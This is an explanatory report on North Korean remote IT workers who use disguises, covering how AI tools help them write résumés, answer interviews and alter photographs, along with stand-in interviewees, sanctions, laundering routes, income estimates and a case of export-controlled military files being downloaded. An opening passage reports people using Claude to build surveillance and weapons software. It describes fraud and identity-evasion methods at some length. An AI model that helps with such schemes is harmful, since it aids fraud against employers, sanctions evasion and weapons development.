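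One consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. A Russian freelance team used one of its nine accounts to program a swarm of attack drones. It used the other eight only for ordinary freelance work, which shows that programmers in another heavily sanctioned country were using Claude for their normal business. Anthropic doesn't say whether the team deceived its clients.

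In March 2026, Microsoft had not yet seen malicious groups make large-scale use of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Microsoft attributed this mainly to reliability problems. Six months later, most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's report involved AI that carried out or coordinated the work itself.

This makes the argument about training stronger than it was in 2025. A worker who can give Claude a whole task needs less knowledge than one who has to ask for each step and fit the pieces together. But the weapons developers in these newer cases already had expertise in the hardware they were programming, and the Yemeni group still had a rocket test that apparently failed, then went back to Claude to find out why. Someone has to notice when the software doesn't work, and if a remote worker can't, the employer will point it out.

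## A job-application team watched from inside

The closest view of how disguised remote IT workers get hired comes from Nisos, an American firm that investigates fraud and insider threats for companies. In June 2025, a man calling himself Joseph applied to Nisos for a job as lead AI architect. The firm suspected that he was North Korean, but hired him and watched what he did with its laptop.

### Hiring the suspect

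Joseph claimed to live in Florida and have more than ten years of experience. His résumé repeated so much of the job advertisement that a chatbot had probably written it, according to Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026). During a video interview, he kept looking away from the camera. The interviewers asked him about a made-up hurricane that they said had just hit Florida. Joseph began with "How can I say?", looked at another screen, and said his home had seen only minor rain and wind.

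Nisos involved law enforcement, gave Joseph a freelance contract and sent a monitored laptop to a Florida address he supplied. The laptop's camera showed a closet full of computers. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* reports about 40 devices on the network, 20 of them active in the laptop farm. Farms of this size may be getting rarer. In October 2026, the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* confirmed that the workers now use more laptop farms with fewer laptops in each, which court cases had only suggested.

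Nisos never paid Joseph. In *Detecting, mitigating and managing the modern insider threat* (2026), a podcast by the Australian law firm Allens, Nisos's chief executive, Ryan LaSalle, explains that the company kept inventing reasons why the work couldn't start. Joseph spent much of each day applying for other jobs and sent 1,600 applications in three months. He may have applied more than usual because Nisos gave him nothing else to do. Nisos could read his email, so it warned companies that were about to interview him.

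Joseph then logged in to his team's server on Discord, a chat service, and saved the password in his Google account. Nisos now had access to the whole team's records and no longer needed him. When he asked about his pay, the firm told him there wasn't enough work and got its laptop back.

### Up to 22 people and a leaderboard

Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* describes a team with an administrator, an administrative manager, team leads and up to 22 operatives, each of whom ran one to four false personas. One member dealt only with the American facilitators. Most of the others applied for jobs, interviewed and did the work.

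The team kept a leaderboard of applications, interviews and offers. It penalised members for wasting effort if they applied for jobs that required time in an office. *The Cell* (2026), by Rubrik, a data-security company that co-produced a podcast about the investigation, describes a channel called "horror" where members shared failed attempts so that others could learn from them. Members also swapped tips, such as what a university mascot is and why an interviewer might ask about one.

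Nisos is highly confident that the team was North Korean, mainly because its methods matched those in known cases. The members wrote only in English to hide their native language. At least three mentioned a place called Tarak, which Nisos thinks is probably Taraksan in North Korea, but others worked elsewhere.

Once hired, an operative could do the whole job alone. Sometimes an American attended the meetings while the operative did the work, and the two probably split the pay equally. In other cases the operative attended the meetings and paid a subcontractor to do the work, so the team could use cheap human labour instead of AI, even for programming. One employer discovered a subcontracting arrangement when the supposed employee vanished and a developer in India demanded $10,000 in back pay for building an entire app.

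### What the application numbers mean

Nisos (2026) counted at least 166,893 applications, 21,645 interviews and 76 job offers between December 2024 and September 2025. The table compares these totals with the figures for two team members.

| Who applied | Period | Applications | Interviews | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team | About nine months | 166,893 | 21,645 | 76 |
| Average per operative, assuming 22 | About nine months | 7,586 | 984 | 3.5 |
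| Top of the leaderboard | Not stated | 26,688 | 5,781 | Not stated |
| Joseph | Three months | 1,600 | Not stated | Not stated |

About 13 percent of applications led to an interview, and one interview in 285 led to an offer. That makes one offer for every 2,200 applications, or 0.05 percent. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* gives the rate from application to offer as 0.35 percent, but that is the rate from interview to offer. LaSalle's rule of thumb, four jobs from 1,600 applications, implies a success rate more than five times the team's.

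The interview count is hard to take literally. An average of 984 in nine months is about five per working day, which is just possible if most were short calls with recruiters. If the leaderboard covers the same nine months, the top member had about 30 per working day. Nobody can do that many live interviews, so the figure probably includes automated screenings, invitations, or interviews that other people did under the same name. Rubrik says the team sent 160,000 applications between June and September, which would make the daily numbers even higher, so Nisos' longer period is more plausible.

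Another security company's data also suggest that Nisos counted interviews loosely. Okta, which sells login software, tracked more than 130 identities linked to the scheme through mid-2025 and found just over 6,500 initial interviews, or about 50 per identity, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *North Korean IT workers target healthcare jobs*. Even if all 22 of the operatives Nisos watched had run four personas each, they would have averaged almost 250 interviews per persona. That is about five times Okta's figure, a large gap, though Okta may have missed many interviews.

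The number of offers that turned into jobs is unknown because Nisos counted only offers, and a background check or a request to meet in person can still end the process after an offer. Allens mentions five American companies that employed members of the team at the same time. Some members held as many as four jobs at once, though not for the whole year. One worker got a placement at an American nuclear utility but lost it before Nisos raised the alarm.

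Sending more applications doesn't necessarily bring many more offers. The Wall Street Journal followed a smaller team, led by someone codenamed "Eagle Vision", for over a year. *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces*, Asia Business Daily's second-hand account of the investigation, reports that the team applied to more than 1,000 companies in just over three months and received at least nine offers. That is roughly one offer per 110 companies, compared with one per 2,200 applications for the team that Nisos watched. The comparison is inexact because a team can apply to the same company several times, but it suggests that the larger team wasted a lot of effort on jobs it had little chance of getting.

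### How much of the applying did AI do?

The team used AI to generate a résumé for each job description. Joseph sent about 25 applications a day, a rate someone could reach without AI by attaching the same résumé to each.

OpenAI saw the same practice in the user accounts it described in February 2025. The users had its models tailor résumés and profiles to particular vacancies and invent additional people to act as references. They also used the models to write social media posts recruiting real people to host laptops or lend their identities.

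In June 2025, OpenAI described more accounts whose main operators had tried to automate résumé writing, using job descriptions and stored personas. Other users appeared to be contractors who handled applications or looked after equipment, some of them in the United States. OpenAI didn't measure how many applications or jobs resulted in either case.

AI doesn't account for all of the high volume of applications. According to the FBI, North Koreans also pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply by hand to as many jobs as possible. They would have little reason to do this if software could complete the whole process cheaply and without arousing suspicion. Nisos' figures don't include a comparison with a team that worked without AI, so we can't tell from them how many of the 166,893 applications AI made possible.

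### Answers on the screen

AI helped the team more directly once an interview began. LaSalle describes an assistant that listened to the interviewer, translated the questions and suggested answers that fitted the persona's career. At first the operatives read the answers from a second screen, but their eye movements gave them away. They then put the text in a transparent layer over the video call so they could read it while facing the interviewer. They also practised their accents with training apps.

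Sometimes an American attended the interview instead, while an operative supplied the technical answers remotely. Oleksandr Didenko's customers were using this older method by 2020. Aidan Raney, founder of the investigations firm Farnsworth Intelligence, posed as an American willing to help and had two video calls with three or four men who all called themselves Ben. Fortune (2025) reports that North Koreans use remote-desktop tools to coach such helpers through a recruiter's questions.

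The AI assistant lets someone with weak English attempt an interview alone, but the team still needed 285 interviews for each offer. Some of those failures must have been the ordinary rejections every applicant gets, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the assistant helped.

### Altered photographs and altered faces

A false photograph is much easier to produce than a false face on a live call, though people often call both deepfakes. A forger can spend hours getting one photograph right, while a live face has to move and speak convincingly throughout the interview.

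The evidence for altered photographs is strong. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 admitted that it had hired a North Korean who used a stolen identity and an AI image (Rowe, *US Cybersecurity Firm Accidentally Hires North Korean Hacker*, 2024). *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (Axios, 2024) reports that KnowBe4 had held four video interviews and confirmed that the person on screen matched the photograph. The simplest explanation is that somebody had altered the photograph to look like the worker, who then showed his own face in the interviews.

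Similarly, the team that Nisos watched obtained driver's licences through state websites, then changed the photographs to match whoever would attend the interview or take the drug test. Microsoft reported in June 2025 that workers were using an AI tool to put their own faces on stolen documents. Microsoft had also seen workers experiment with voice-changing software, but not with altered voice and video together.

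There is less evidence of altered faces in live interviews. The best comes from the Wall Street Journal, which obtained one North Korean team's browser records and interview recordings. The team turned to face-altering tools after hiring managers became better at spotting fraud. The Journal doesn't report how many interviews the team used them in, or whether any of the nine offers depended on them.

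There is much less evidence for claims that the practice is common. Axios wrote in 2024 that "many" candidates used AI to change their voices or images during calls, but gave no count. Gerut (2025) reported in *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months* that the workers used generative AI at "every stage of the hiring process". That could be true even if altered live video were rare, because using a chatbot to write interview answers would also count. OpenAI did not see the accounts it banned in February 2025 use its speech-to-speech tools, though the users could have used another company's.

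Some reports also make the evidence sound stronger than it is. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* mentions AI-generated video in calls and interviews while covering an investigation by the security company Huntress. But the cases Huntress describes involve altered photographs and forged documents, and one worker was reluctant to appear on camera.

### Paying someone else to sit the interview

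Several teams of North Korean programmers have recruited people abroad and paid them to sit job interviews. The teams would have little need to do this if AI could reliably give a programmer another face and fluent English.

Flare's *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* (2026) draws on internal documents that the security company found on systems it believes North Koreans operated. Flare identified at least 14 named Iranian recruits, at least two of whom received formal offers from American employers. One facilitator, codenamed Sea, applied for more than 100 jobs a day as an invented American called Jack Long. When a company replied, an Iranian developer named Hasan took the call. Sea had rewritten Long's résumé to match Hasan's actual skills.

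The recruits were real programmers, and they solved the coding problems themselves. Recruiters cared a lot about their English. One searched online for whether Iranians or Lebanese spoke better English, and another rejected a candidate over their English. An offer letter from August 2024 promised $500 a month for part-time work as an "Interview Associate", rising to $2,700 once the person had a job. A separate advertisement offered $1,500 a month for attending company meetings while somebody else did the programming.

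*北, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* (Hong, 2026) summarises in Korean a September 2026 NBC News story that linked the use of foreign interviewees to employers' stricter checks. North Koreans had used AI filters to disguise themselves on video. Some employers responded by asking candidates to make movements that might expose a filter, or to criticise Kim Jong Un. The summary lists interviewees from Iran, Syria, Lebanon and South Africa. Flare lists Saudi Arabia instead of South Africa, apparently because one facilitator wrote only "SA".

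This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Some of Flare's documents date from 2024, and Didenko was renting out stand-ins in 2020, so teams were paying people to appear on camera well before the recent checks. Even with a perfect face filter, a North Korean may also refuse a request to insult Kim, while an Iranian can agree without fear of the secret police.

The FBI says teams are hiring more helpers to evade improved detection, recover from police action and hold more jobs at once. The last reason would apply even if AI impersonation worked well, since one operative can't attend two meetings at the same time. Americans also take urine tests and give fingerprints for the workers, which video software can't do.

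Still, the hiring is good evidence that these teams couldn't adequately replace recruits with AI impersonation, since doing so would have avoided the problems recruits bring. Recruits cost money and need coaching, and some complain about their pay or have to leave for military service. They also give investigators a way in. Raney learned how one group worked by pretending to be a willing helper, and Hayden McKenzie, an independent researcher, persuaded another team to grant access to its online workspaces.

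Some stand-ins don't need to be programmers. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) follows a young woman called Jasmine, whom the team chose as a "caller" for her spoken English. She had no technical skills and had never been to an interview, but within days the team put her in front of a client's chief executive. An AI assistant that supplies technical answers could make people like Jasmine more useful. If so, better AI would increase the number of people who can act as stand-ins before it removed the need for them.

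### Jobs outside programming

North Koreans have also started to take jobs that require little or no programming. Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes five people whom the company identified in 2026 as likely North Koreans working for its customers. Their jobs were in IT, sales and marketing, and medicine.

Three of the five worked in healthcare for an Australian customer and claimed to be Chinese. Two had supplied electricity bills that seemed to come from the same cheap online template, with the same misspellings. Huntress found the other two at financial companies in August. One appeared to work in sales or marketing and had browser tools for translation and English pronunciation. That person's identity documents had valid numbers but an altered photograph.

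Five cases are too few to show how far the workers have moved away from programming. A job in healthcare may not be medical, and Huntress doesn't describe what the three employees in Australia did. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (2025) had already found the scheme in finance and healthcare, but many of the healthcare applications were for technical work such as building mobile apps and record-keeping systems. More than 70 percent of the roles pursued by the team Nisos watched were in software engineering, development or data.

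AI could make other occupations easier to enter, because a model that writes code can also write marketing copy or answer customers' emails. Selling by phone or video would be harder, for the same reasons that interviews are. Fortune reports that North Koreans have posed as architects, engineers and heating and ventilation specialists, and used AI to produce blueprints and municipal approvals. Programmers doing this work depend on the model for professional knowledge they lack, and clients may not discover mistakes in the drawings until construction begins.

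## How much the work earns and how the money moves

If AI helps disguised workers win more jobs or do more work in each, North Korea's income from them should rise. The highest official estimate of that income, from the US Treasury, is nearly $800 million for 2024. The Treasury has sanctioned people who moved the money, but it traced only a tiny fraction of that amount to them. Evidence from individual teams of workers suggests that the true total is closer to the lowest official estimate than to the highest.

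### The people on the sanctions list

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, published on 12 March 2026, names six people and two companies. On 28 October the Treasury added ten people and the First Financial and Technical Development Center, an organisation in Russia that North Korea controls. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026) summarises the second action. The table lists the people for whom the Treasury gave a figure for the money they moved.

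| Who | What they did, according to the Treasury | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen Quang Viet, head of a company in Vietnam | Converted money into cryptocurrency for North Koreans, including IT workers' pay | About $2.5 million | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 |
| Vitold Obertas, Russian | Converted cryptocurrency and other currencies for North Korean officials | Nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency, at least $1.25 million in other money | Since January 2025 |
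| Ilya Boykov, Russian | Exchanged cryptocurrency for Alis, a North Korean company | $3.5 million | Since 2024 |
| Kim Ki Hyok, leader of a group of workers in Russia | Transferred the group's cryptocurrency | Nearly $500,000 | Since 2024 |
| Kim Hyo Dong, leader of another group | Arranged transfers | Over $100,000 | Since December 2023 |
| Yun Song Guk, leader of a group in Boten, Laos | Arranged dozens of payments for IT work with Hoang Minh Quang, a facilitator | Over $70,000 | Not stated |

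Reports differ on the amount for Obertas. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) gives at least $3.5 million in cryptocurrency, the same as for Boykov. *U.S. sanctions two Russian nationals for helping North Korea exchange cryptocurrency* (The Insider, 2026) and Newsroom America both give the two smaller amounts, which total $3.25 million, probably the correct figure.

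These sums are allegations. A designation is an administrative act, so the Treasury didn't have to prove them in court first.

### From a client's payment to Pyongyang

Clients believe they are paying an ordinary freelancer or employee. GitLab found the financial records of one group in Beijing, Kil-Nam Kang's team, whose clients paid through online payment companies. The team's members then withdrew the money into Chinese bank accounts. People need a Chinese identity card to use Chinese banks, and the team kept images of several cards. It also had records for at least three banks. Each member had two to four outside contacts, in countries including Canada and Sri Lanka. GitLab thinks these contacts almost certainly included active facilitators, though some may have been victims of identity theft.

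Kang's team could therefore get paid through ordinary financial companies, as long as it had enough names to use. This seems common. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from IT work or stolen cryptocurrency.

Other teams convert their pay into cryptocurrency, which they can send abroad without using a bank that might check names against a sanctions list. Nguyen did this for North Koreans, including workers from Amnokgang, a North Korean company that manages IT teams overseas. Obertas also worked for Amnokgang. In Russia, Kim Ki Hyok monitored a group of workers, checked that they met their earnings targets and sent the money on. Greig describes him as a senior employee of Alis, the company for which Boykov exchanged cryptocurrency. Boykov also tracked transactions and helped with logistics.

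North Korea doesn't always need a broker to turn the cryptocurrency into cash. The Monitoring Team found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar, in deals for military equipment and raw materials such as copper. Money spent this way may never enter a bank account that North Korea controls.

Some of the people and companies that move the workers' pay also buy goods for the weapons programme. The March list included two associates of Kim Se Un, whom the United States had already sanctioned for helping North Korea obtain nuclear supplies. One of them, Do Phi Khanh, probably let Kim use his identity to open bank accounts and launder IT workers' earnings. The other helped Kim open accounts and make cryptocurrency transactions, and in 2022 arranged a deal in counterfeit cigarettes worth more than $200,000. Amnokgang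 also buys and sells military technology through its overseas networks.

AI doesn't seem to have changed this part of the business much. The Treasury said in October that the networks had used AI tools, among other methods, to earn and transfer money. The only specific example Greig reports is that workers of the First Financial and Technical Development Center used AI when applying for American jobs. The people on the list were useful because they had real names, could open accounts or knew someone who would exchange the money.

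Nguyen, Obertas and Boykov together handled about $9.25 million. Over the periods the Treasury gives, that is a little over $4 million a year, or about half of one percent of $800 million. Some of Nguyen's share may not have come from IT work. The designations therefore confirm very little of the $800 million, but this doesn't show that the figure is wrong, since the Treasury can name only the brokers it has found, and much of the money goes through Chinese banks.

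### Where the official totals come from

Three official estimates of the workers' total income are widely used. The UN Panel of Experts estimated $250 million to $600 million a year in its last report before it closed in 2024. The Monitoring Team estimated $350 million to $800 million for 2024. In March 2026, the Treasury wrote that the schemes had generated nearly $800 million in 2024.

The Panel relied heavily on information from UN member states, and neither it nor the Monitoring Team had access to North Korea's accounts. Such estimates normally depend on assumptions about how many workers there are and how much each earns, both of which are very uncertain.

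The U.S. Department of the Treasury gave no method or range for its figure in its March announcement. The figure is almost the same as the top of the Monitoring Team's range for the same year, and the United States is a member of the Team. The Treasury most likely took the upper end of that range, so the two figures shouldn't count as independent evidence. Baker McKenzie repeated the Treasury's figure to its clients without mentioning the range, while the CSIS essay includes the full range.

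It also isn't clear what the $800 million includes. The Treasury presented it as revenue for weapons programmes, but said the government takes only "the majority" of the workers' wages. If the sum is what clients paid, the state received less. The Monitoring Team describes a rule that half of a worker's income goes to the parent organisation, which would come to about $400 million. The government and the worker's superiors would take more out of the other half.

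The figure may include money that isn't pay. Workers also extort employers, sell stolen data and sometimes steal cryptocurrency. According to 38 North, some of these thieves seem to be programmers who are less skilled at hiding stolen money than North Korea's specialist hackers. Governments could reasonably count what they steal as either IT workers' income or theft, and might mistakenly count it as both.

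### Can so few workers earn so much?

The Monitoring Team's estimates for each country add up to roughly 1,600 to 3,000 workers in early 2025, including those inside North Korea. The UN experts' older estimate of 3,000 to 10,000 covered only workers abroad. The next table shows the Monitoring Team's income range divided by each of these numbers.

| Total income in a year | With 1,600 workers | With 3,000 workers | With 10,000 workers |
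|---|---|---|---|
| $350 million | $219,000 each | $117,000 each | $35,000 each |
| $800 million | $500,000 each | $267,000 each | $80,000 each |

The usual minimum quota of $10,000 a month comes to $120,000 a year, so 3,000 workers who each just met it would bring in about the lowest official total. To reach $800 million, the same 3,000 would have to average more than twice the quota, and 1,600 workers would have to average over four times the quota.

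Some workers do earn that much. The American agencies wrote in their 2022 guidance that individuals could make more than $300,000 a year in some cases. But they gave this as an example of high earnings, and the total would reach $800 million only if the average worker earned close to that amount.

Kang's records show what a less successful team brings in. Each member earned about $14,000 a quarter, which is roughly $4,700 a month or $56,000 a year. Even the team's own target works out at only a little over $5,000 a month per member, about half the usual quota. (GitLab's average of $117,000 a quarter for the whole team is slightly too high if the records cover all fifteen quarters. The total of $1.64 million gives $109,000.)

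According to the October designations, six workers in Russia together earned more than $750,000 for the First Financial and Technical Development Center from 2025 onwards, an average of more than $125,000 each. If they earned this over the 22 months to the end of October 2026, each averaged about $5,700 a month, not much more than Kang's team. If the Treasury's records stop at the end of 2025, the average is about $10,400 a month, which would meet the quota.

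If every worker earned what Kang's did, North Korea would need about 6,250 of them to make $350 million and more than 14,000 to make $800 million. Kang's team may well earn less than average, since it builds websites and mobile apps for freelance clients, and a salaried job at an American company usually pays better. But the more workers there are who earn this little, the more the others must earn to reach either total. If 2,000 of 3,000 workers earned $56,000 each, the other 1,000 would need about $240,000 each to bring the total to $350 million, which a few good salaries could provide. To bring it to $800 million, they would need almost $690,000 each.

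Income per placement gives a similar result. The average American company in the Chapman case paid about $55,000, so $800 million would require around 14,500 placements in a year, or almost five for each of 3,000 workers. For $350 million the number is about 6,400, or two each. Known workers have held four jobs at once, but few could do that all year. If all 76 offers to the team that Nisos watched had led to jobs paying this average, its 22 operatives would have earned about $190,000 each from nine months of offers, or about $250,000 each at the same pace over a full year. That is close to the $267,000 that each of 3,000 workers would need to earn to reach $800 million, but it assumes that every offer led to a job, and every other team would have to earn as much.

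The $800 million figure is harder to compare with the number of known laptop farms, because freelancers often don't need one. Chapman's workers made $5.7 million a year, so $800 million equals the income of about 140 operations as large as hers. American investigators haven't reported nearly that many farms of that size, though many workers have clients in Europe and Asia.

The lower part of the official range is therefore plausible if the Monitoring Team's count of workers is right. A total near $800 million probably means that there are many more workers, that a minority earn extraordinary sums, or that the figure includes a lot of extortion and theft. An undercount is quite possible because the workers are hard to count. But a government that cites both $800 million and the Monitoring Team's count should explain how they are consistent.

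### Has income risen since generative AI?

The official estimates appear to show a rise in earnings. The midpoint of the Panel's range is $425 million, and the midpoint of the Monitoring Team's is $575 million, about 35 percent more. The estimated number of workers fell over the same period. Together, the figures imply that each worker earned far more than before, just as generative AI became widely available.

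The estimates aren't comparable, so the apparent increase is not strong evidence of AI's effect. Their ranges overlap between $350 million and $600 million, so income could have stayed the same or fallen. Different bodies produced them, and the Monitoring Team had help from several companies that track the workers. The Team also counted workers inside North Korea, while the older workforce estimate left them out. A change in counting could explain the whole difference.

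Reported activity can also rise because detection improves. Fortune (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security software company, saw North Korean IT worker activity double in 2025. By then, CrowdStrike's customers had received many more warnings about these workers, so they probably caught a larger share of them. Incident counts are also a poor measure of income, because AI makes it easy to send more applications and most applications earn nothing.

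Remote hiring is the best alternative to AI as an explanation for any real increase in income, because it spread in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Kang's team was working by 2019 and earned the most in the first half of 2022, when technology companies were still hiring heavily. Income could have risen sharply in those years without governments noticing until much later.

Kang's records don't have the counting problem and show no rise in earnings, but even their low point is hard to interpret. In the third quarter of 2025, when earnings were lowest, Kang stopped tracking Won-Jin Kim, one of the team's consistently high earners, and moved Kim's papers to a folder marked "return to the home country". Losing Kim could have reduced the team's earnings more than public warnings did.

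The official totals also stop too early to show whether AI agents have raised the workers' income. In 2024, AI models could write a cover letter or a piece of code, but they could not yet do most long programming tasks alone. Most of any such increase would therefore have come in 2025 and 2026. For the October 2026 designations, Newsroom America reports only "hundreds of millions of dollars" and does not specify a year.

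### Wages and stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea earns more from stealing cryptocurrency than from disguised work, at least in years with a large theft. The Monitoring Team put the thefts at $1.19 billion or more in 2024, which is 1.5 to 3.5 times its estimate for IT work. It counted only thefts it could attribute to North Korea with high certainty, so the true figure may be higher. The State Department put the 2025 total at over $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

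Around 29 October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) describes it as the biggest such theft in history. The stolen amount equals almost eight years of earnings from IT work at the Treasury's figure, or 18 years at the lowest figure for 2024.

North Korea won't keep all of this money. By 23 November, American authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). That leaves about $3.4 billion. The hackers also have to pay for laundering. The group responsible usually hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers at once, for a lump sum or a percentage, according to a researcher at the security company DTEX (cited in Greig,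 *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, 2026). The launderers then try to break the visible trail between digital wallets. After the Binance theft, according to the blockchain analysis company Elliptic, they created worthless tokens and traded them for the stolen money, so that nothing passed directly from the thieves' wallets to the new ones.

Wages bring in less than theft, but more steadily. The theft from the exchange Bybit accounted for $1.4 billion of the $1.65 billion stolen in the first nine months of 2025. Without it, the hackers would have taken about $250 million, slightly less than the workers would earn in nine months at the low end of the 2024 range. A salary also attracts less attention than a theft. Bybit soon knew that its money was missing, while an employer may pay a disguised worker for years without noticing.

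North Korea's remote IT work and its hacking share people and bank accounts. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds* covers eight people and two organisations that laundered money from both. Some workers also help hackers get into the companies that employ them, though 38 North notes that the Monitoring Team didn't explain whether they do this regularly or only when they get the chance. A worker earning $10,000 a month at a cryptocurrency company could be worth far more to North Korea for access to the company's funds.

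AI may be adding more to North Korea's income from theft than to its income from wages. In November 2026 the FBI described FaceStealer, a scheme in which North Korean hackers invited people to fake video meetings and tricked them into installing malicious software. They filled the meetings with recordings of earlier victims and sometimes with AI-made videos of well-known cryptocurrency figures. The scheme brought in more than $400 million over 18 months, or about $270 million a year, which is three-quarters of the lowest estimate for all disguised IT work in 2024. The FBI didn't say how much of that depended on AI, and the recordings of real people may have accounted for most of it. But a fake face has to convince a victim only until they click a link, while a disguised worker may have to appear on calls with the same colleagues for months.

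## The defence contractor's files: access to controlled technology

In early 2024, someone abroad used a disguised worker's laptop to download export-controlled military files from a defence contractor in California. Prosecutors in Massachusetts have explained in detail how the worker got the job, but they haven't said what the files were about or who received them.

### The New Jersey shell companies

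The contractor was one of more than 100 American companies that hired workers through a group that Kejia Wang, an American citizen, managed from New Jersey. The Justice Department (2025) described the scheme in an indictment of another New Jersey man, Zhenxing Wang, and eight people overseas. Between 2021 and October 2024, the group used the identities of more than 80 Americans and earned the workers at least $5 million. The companies lost at least $3 million to legal fees, network repairs and other costs.

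In 2021, the manager of an IT company in North Korea told Kejia Wang to set up an American business through which its programmers could get work. Kejia Wang registered Hopana Tech that year and Tony WKJ in 2022, and Zhenxing Wang registered a third firm, Independent Lab. All three claimed to develop software, but none had staff. Clients could pay them like ordinary suppliers, and paid about $4.5 million into their accounts. One worker abroad used the stolen identity of Wandee C. When a payment company asked about a deposit in that name, Kejia Wang replied that Wandee was an engineer whom Tony WKJ had outsourced to a client.

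The group also ran background checks on more than 700 Americans through an online service to confirm details such as their addresses and Social Security numbers. It then used at least 39 of those identities. An employer who ran a similar check on one of these names would have found a real person with matching details.

The table shows what four of the employers paid.

| Employer | Wages paid | Period | Other losses |
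|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer, California | $198,850 | January 2023 to May 2024 | $282,298 |
| Semiconductor distributor, Massachusetts | $117,643 | January to November 2023 | Not stated |
| Defence contractor, California (three false employees) | $77,073 | January to April 2024 | About $106,200 |
| Online media company, Massachusetts | $31,365 or $58,168 | April to September 2022 | $63,750 |

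The lower figure for the media company comes from the indictment, and the higher one comes from the separate charges in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Kejia Wang*. With either figure, all three companies with a known loss spent more on the consequences than on the wages. Losses across the whole scheme were smaller than the workers' revenue, so these three cases may be unusually bad, or many of the other companies may never have calculated their losses.

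Both men pleaded guilty. In April 2026, Judge Nathaniel Gorton sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Prosecutors had asked for 96 months for Zhenxing Wang, according to Bloomberg Law's *Feds Want 96 Months for Man Behind North Korean IT Worker Scheme* (2026). The two must forfeit $600,000 of their fees. Kejia Wang must also pay $29,236 in restitution, about 1 percent of the companies' losses.

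### What the worker took

The defence contractor develops equipment that uses AI. On 7 December 2023, two workers applied for jobs there under different stolen names. One applied as Lan Duc N., a name that had been on the semiconductor distributor's payroll until two weeks earlier. The contractor hired both in January 2024 and a third worker in February. All three provided forged identity documents and signed a form claiming to be American citizens.

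Lan Duc N.'s laptop went to Kejia Wang's house and then to Zhenxing Wang, who installed remote-access software on 19 January. Between then and 2 April, someone abroad used the laptop to download files from the contractor's servers. The files contained "technical data and other information", and some were clearly labelled as subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting military technology. The contractor dismissed at least one of the false employees on 3 April, and the last recorded wages for all three date from about then.

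In these regulations, technical data means information needed to design, build, operate or repair military equipment, such as the design of a new sensor or the maintenance instructions for an old one. The Justice Department says many of the stolen files related to sensitive military technology, but it hasn't said how many there were or what equipment they described. The contractor works on AI, so the thief may have taken AI technology, but the court documents don't confirm this. They also don't show where the files went or whether the thief was the person who did the programming.

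### Who broke which law?

The download was almost certainly an illegal export, though no court has ruled on it. The labels are good evidence that at least some of the data was controlled. The person who took it was outside the United States and belonged to a group working for North Korea. The deceived contractor had no reason to apply for an export licence.

The data left the United States, so this was an ordinary export. The deemed export rule would have applied if the person who read the files had been in the United States, for example at Zhenxing Wang's home. Prosecutors haven't said which country the person was in. Members of the group lived in China and the United Arab Emirates, and American policy is to refuse licences for military technology going to China or North Korea.

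The person who took the files is the most obvious violator of the export law. Zhenxing Wang made the theft possible, but a criminal conviction under that law requires a wilful violation, and prosecutors haven't said that he knew about the files. The contractor gave a foreigner access to military data without a licence, which can bring a civil penalty even when a company has been deceived. There is no public sign that the contractor has been penalised, and the Justice Department treats it as a victim.

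None of the charges is under the export law. Kejia Wang admitted conspiring to commit wire and mail fraud, money laundering and identity theft. Zhenxing Wang admitted only the fraud and money laundering conspiracies. Four of the eight overseas defendants also face a sanctions charge for supplying North Korea with services such as banking, and all eight were still at large in April 2026.

In an older case, the Justice Department secured a prison sentence for exporting stolen military data. A software engineer who had worked for two American defence contractors took files about a military aircraft and a missile system to South Korea in 2011, then showed some of them to foreigners to win business. Prosecutors knew who had taken the files, where they went and what they were about. In the Massachusetts case, they may not know this, or may have chosen not to publish it.

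### A nail salon worker on an aviation contract

Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong worked in a nail salon in Bowie, Maryland, while someone in China did software jobs in his name. Vong had met this person, who used the name William James, through a mobile phone game (Gerut, 2025, *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs*). James's messages suggest he was a North Korean living in Shenyang.

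In January 2023, James sent a Virginia technology company a résumé that gave Vong an invented degree and 16 years of programming experience. The job was open only to American citizens. Somebody else, probably a North Korean, did the first interview. Vong did the final one and showed the chief executive his own passport and driver's licence. The company had screenshots from both interviews but didn't compare them until after dismissing him.

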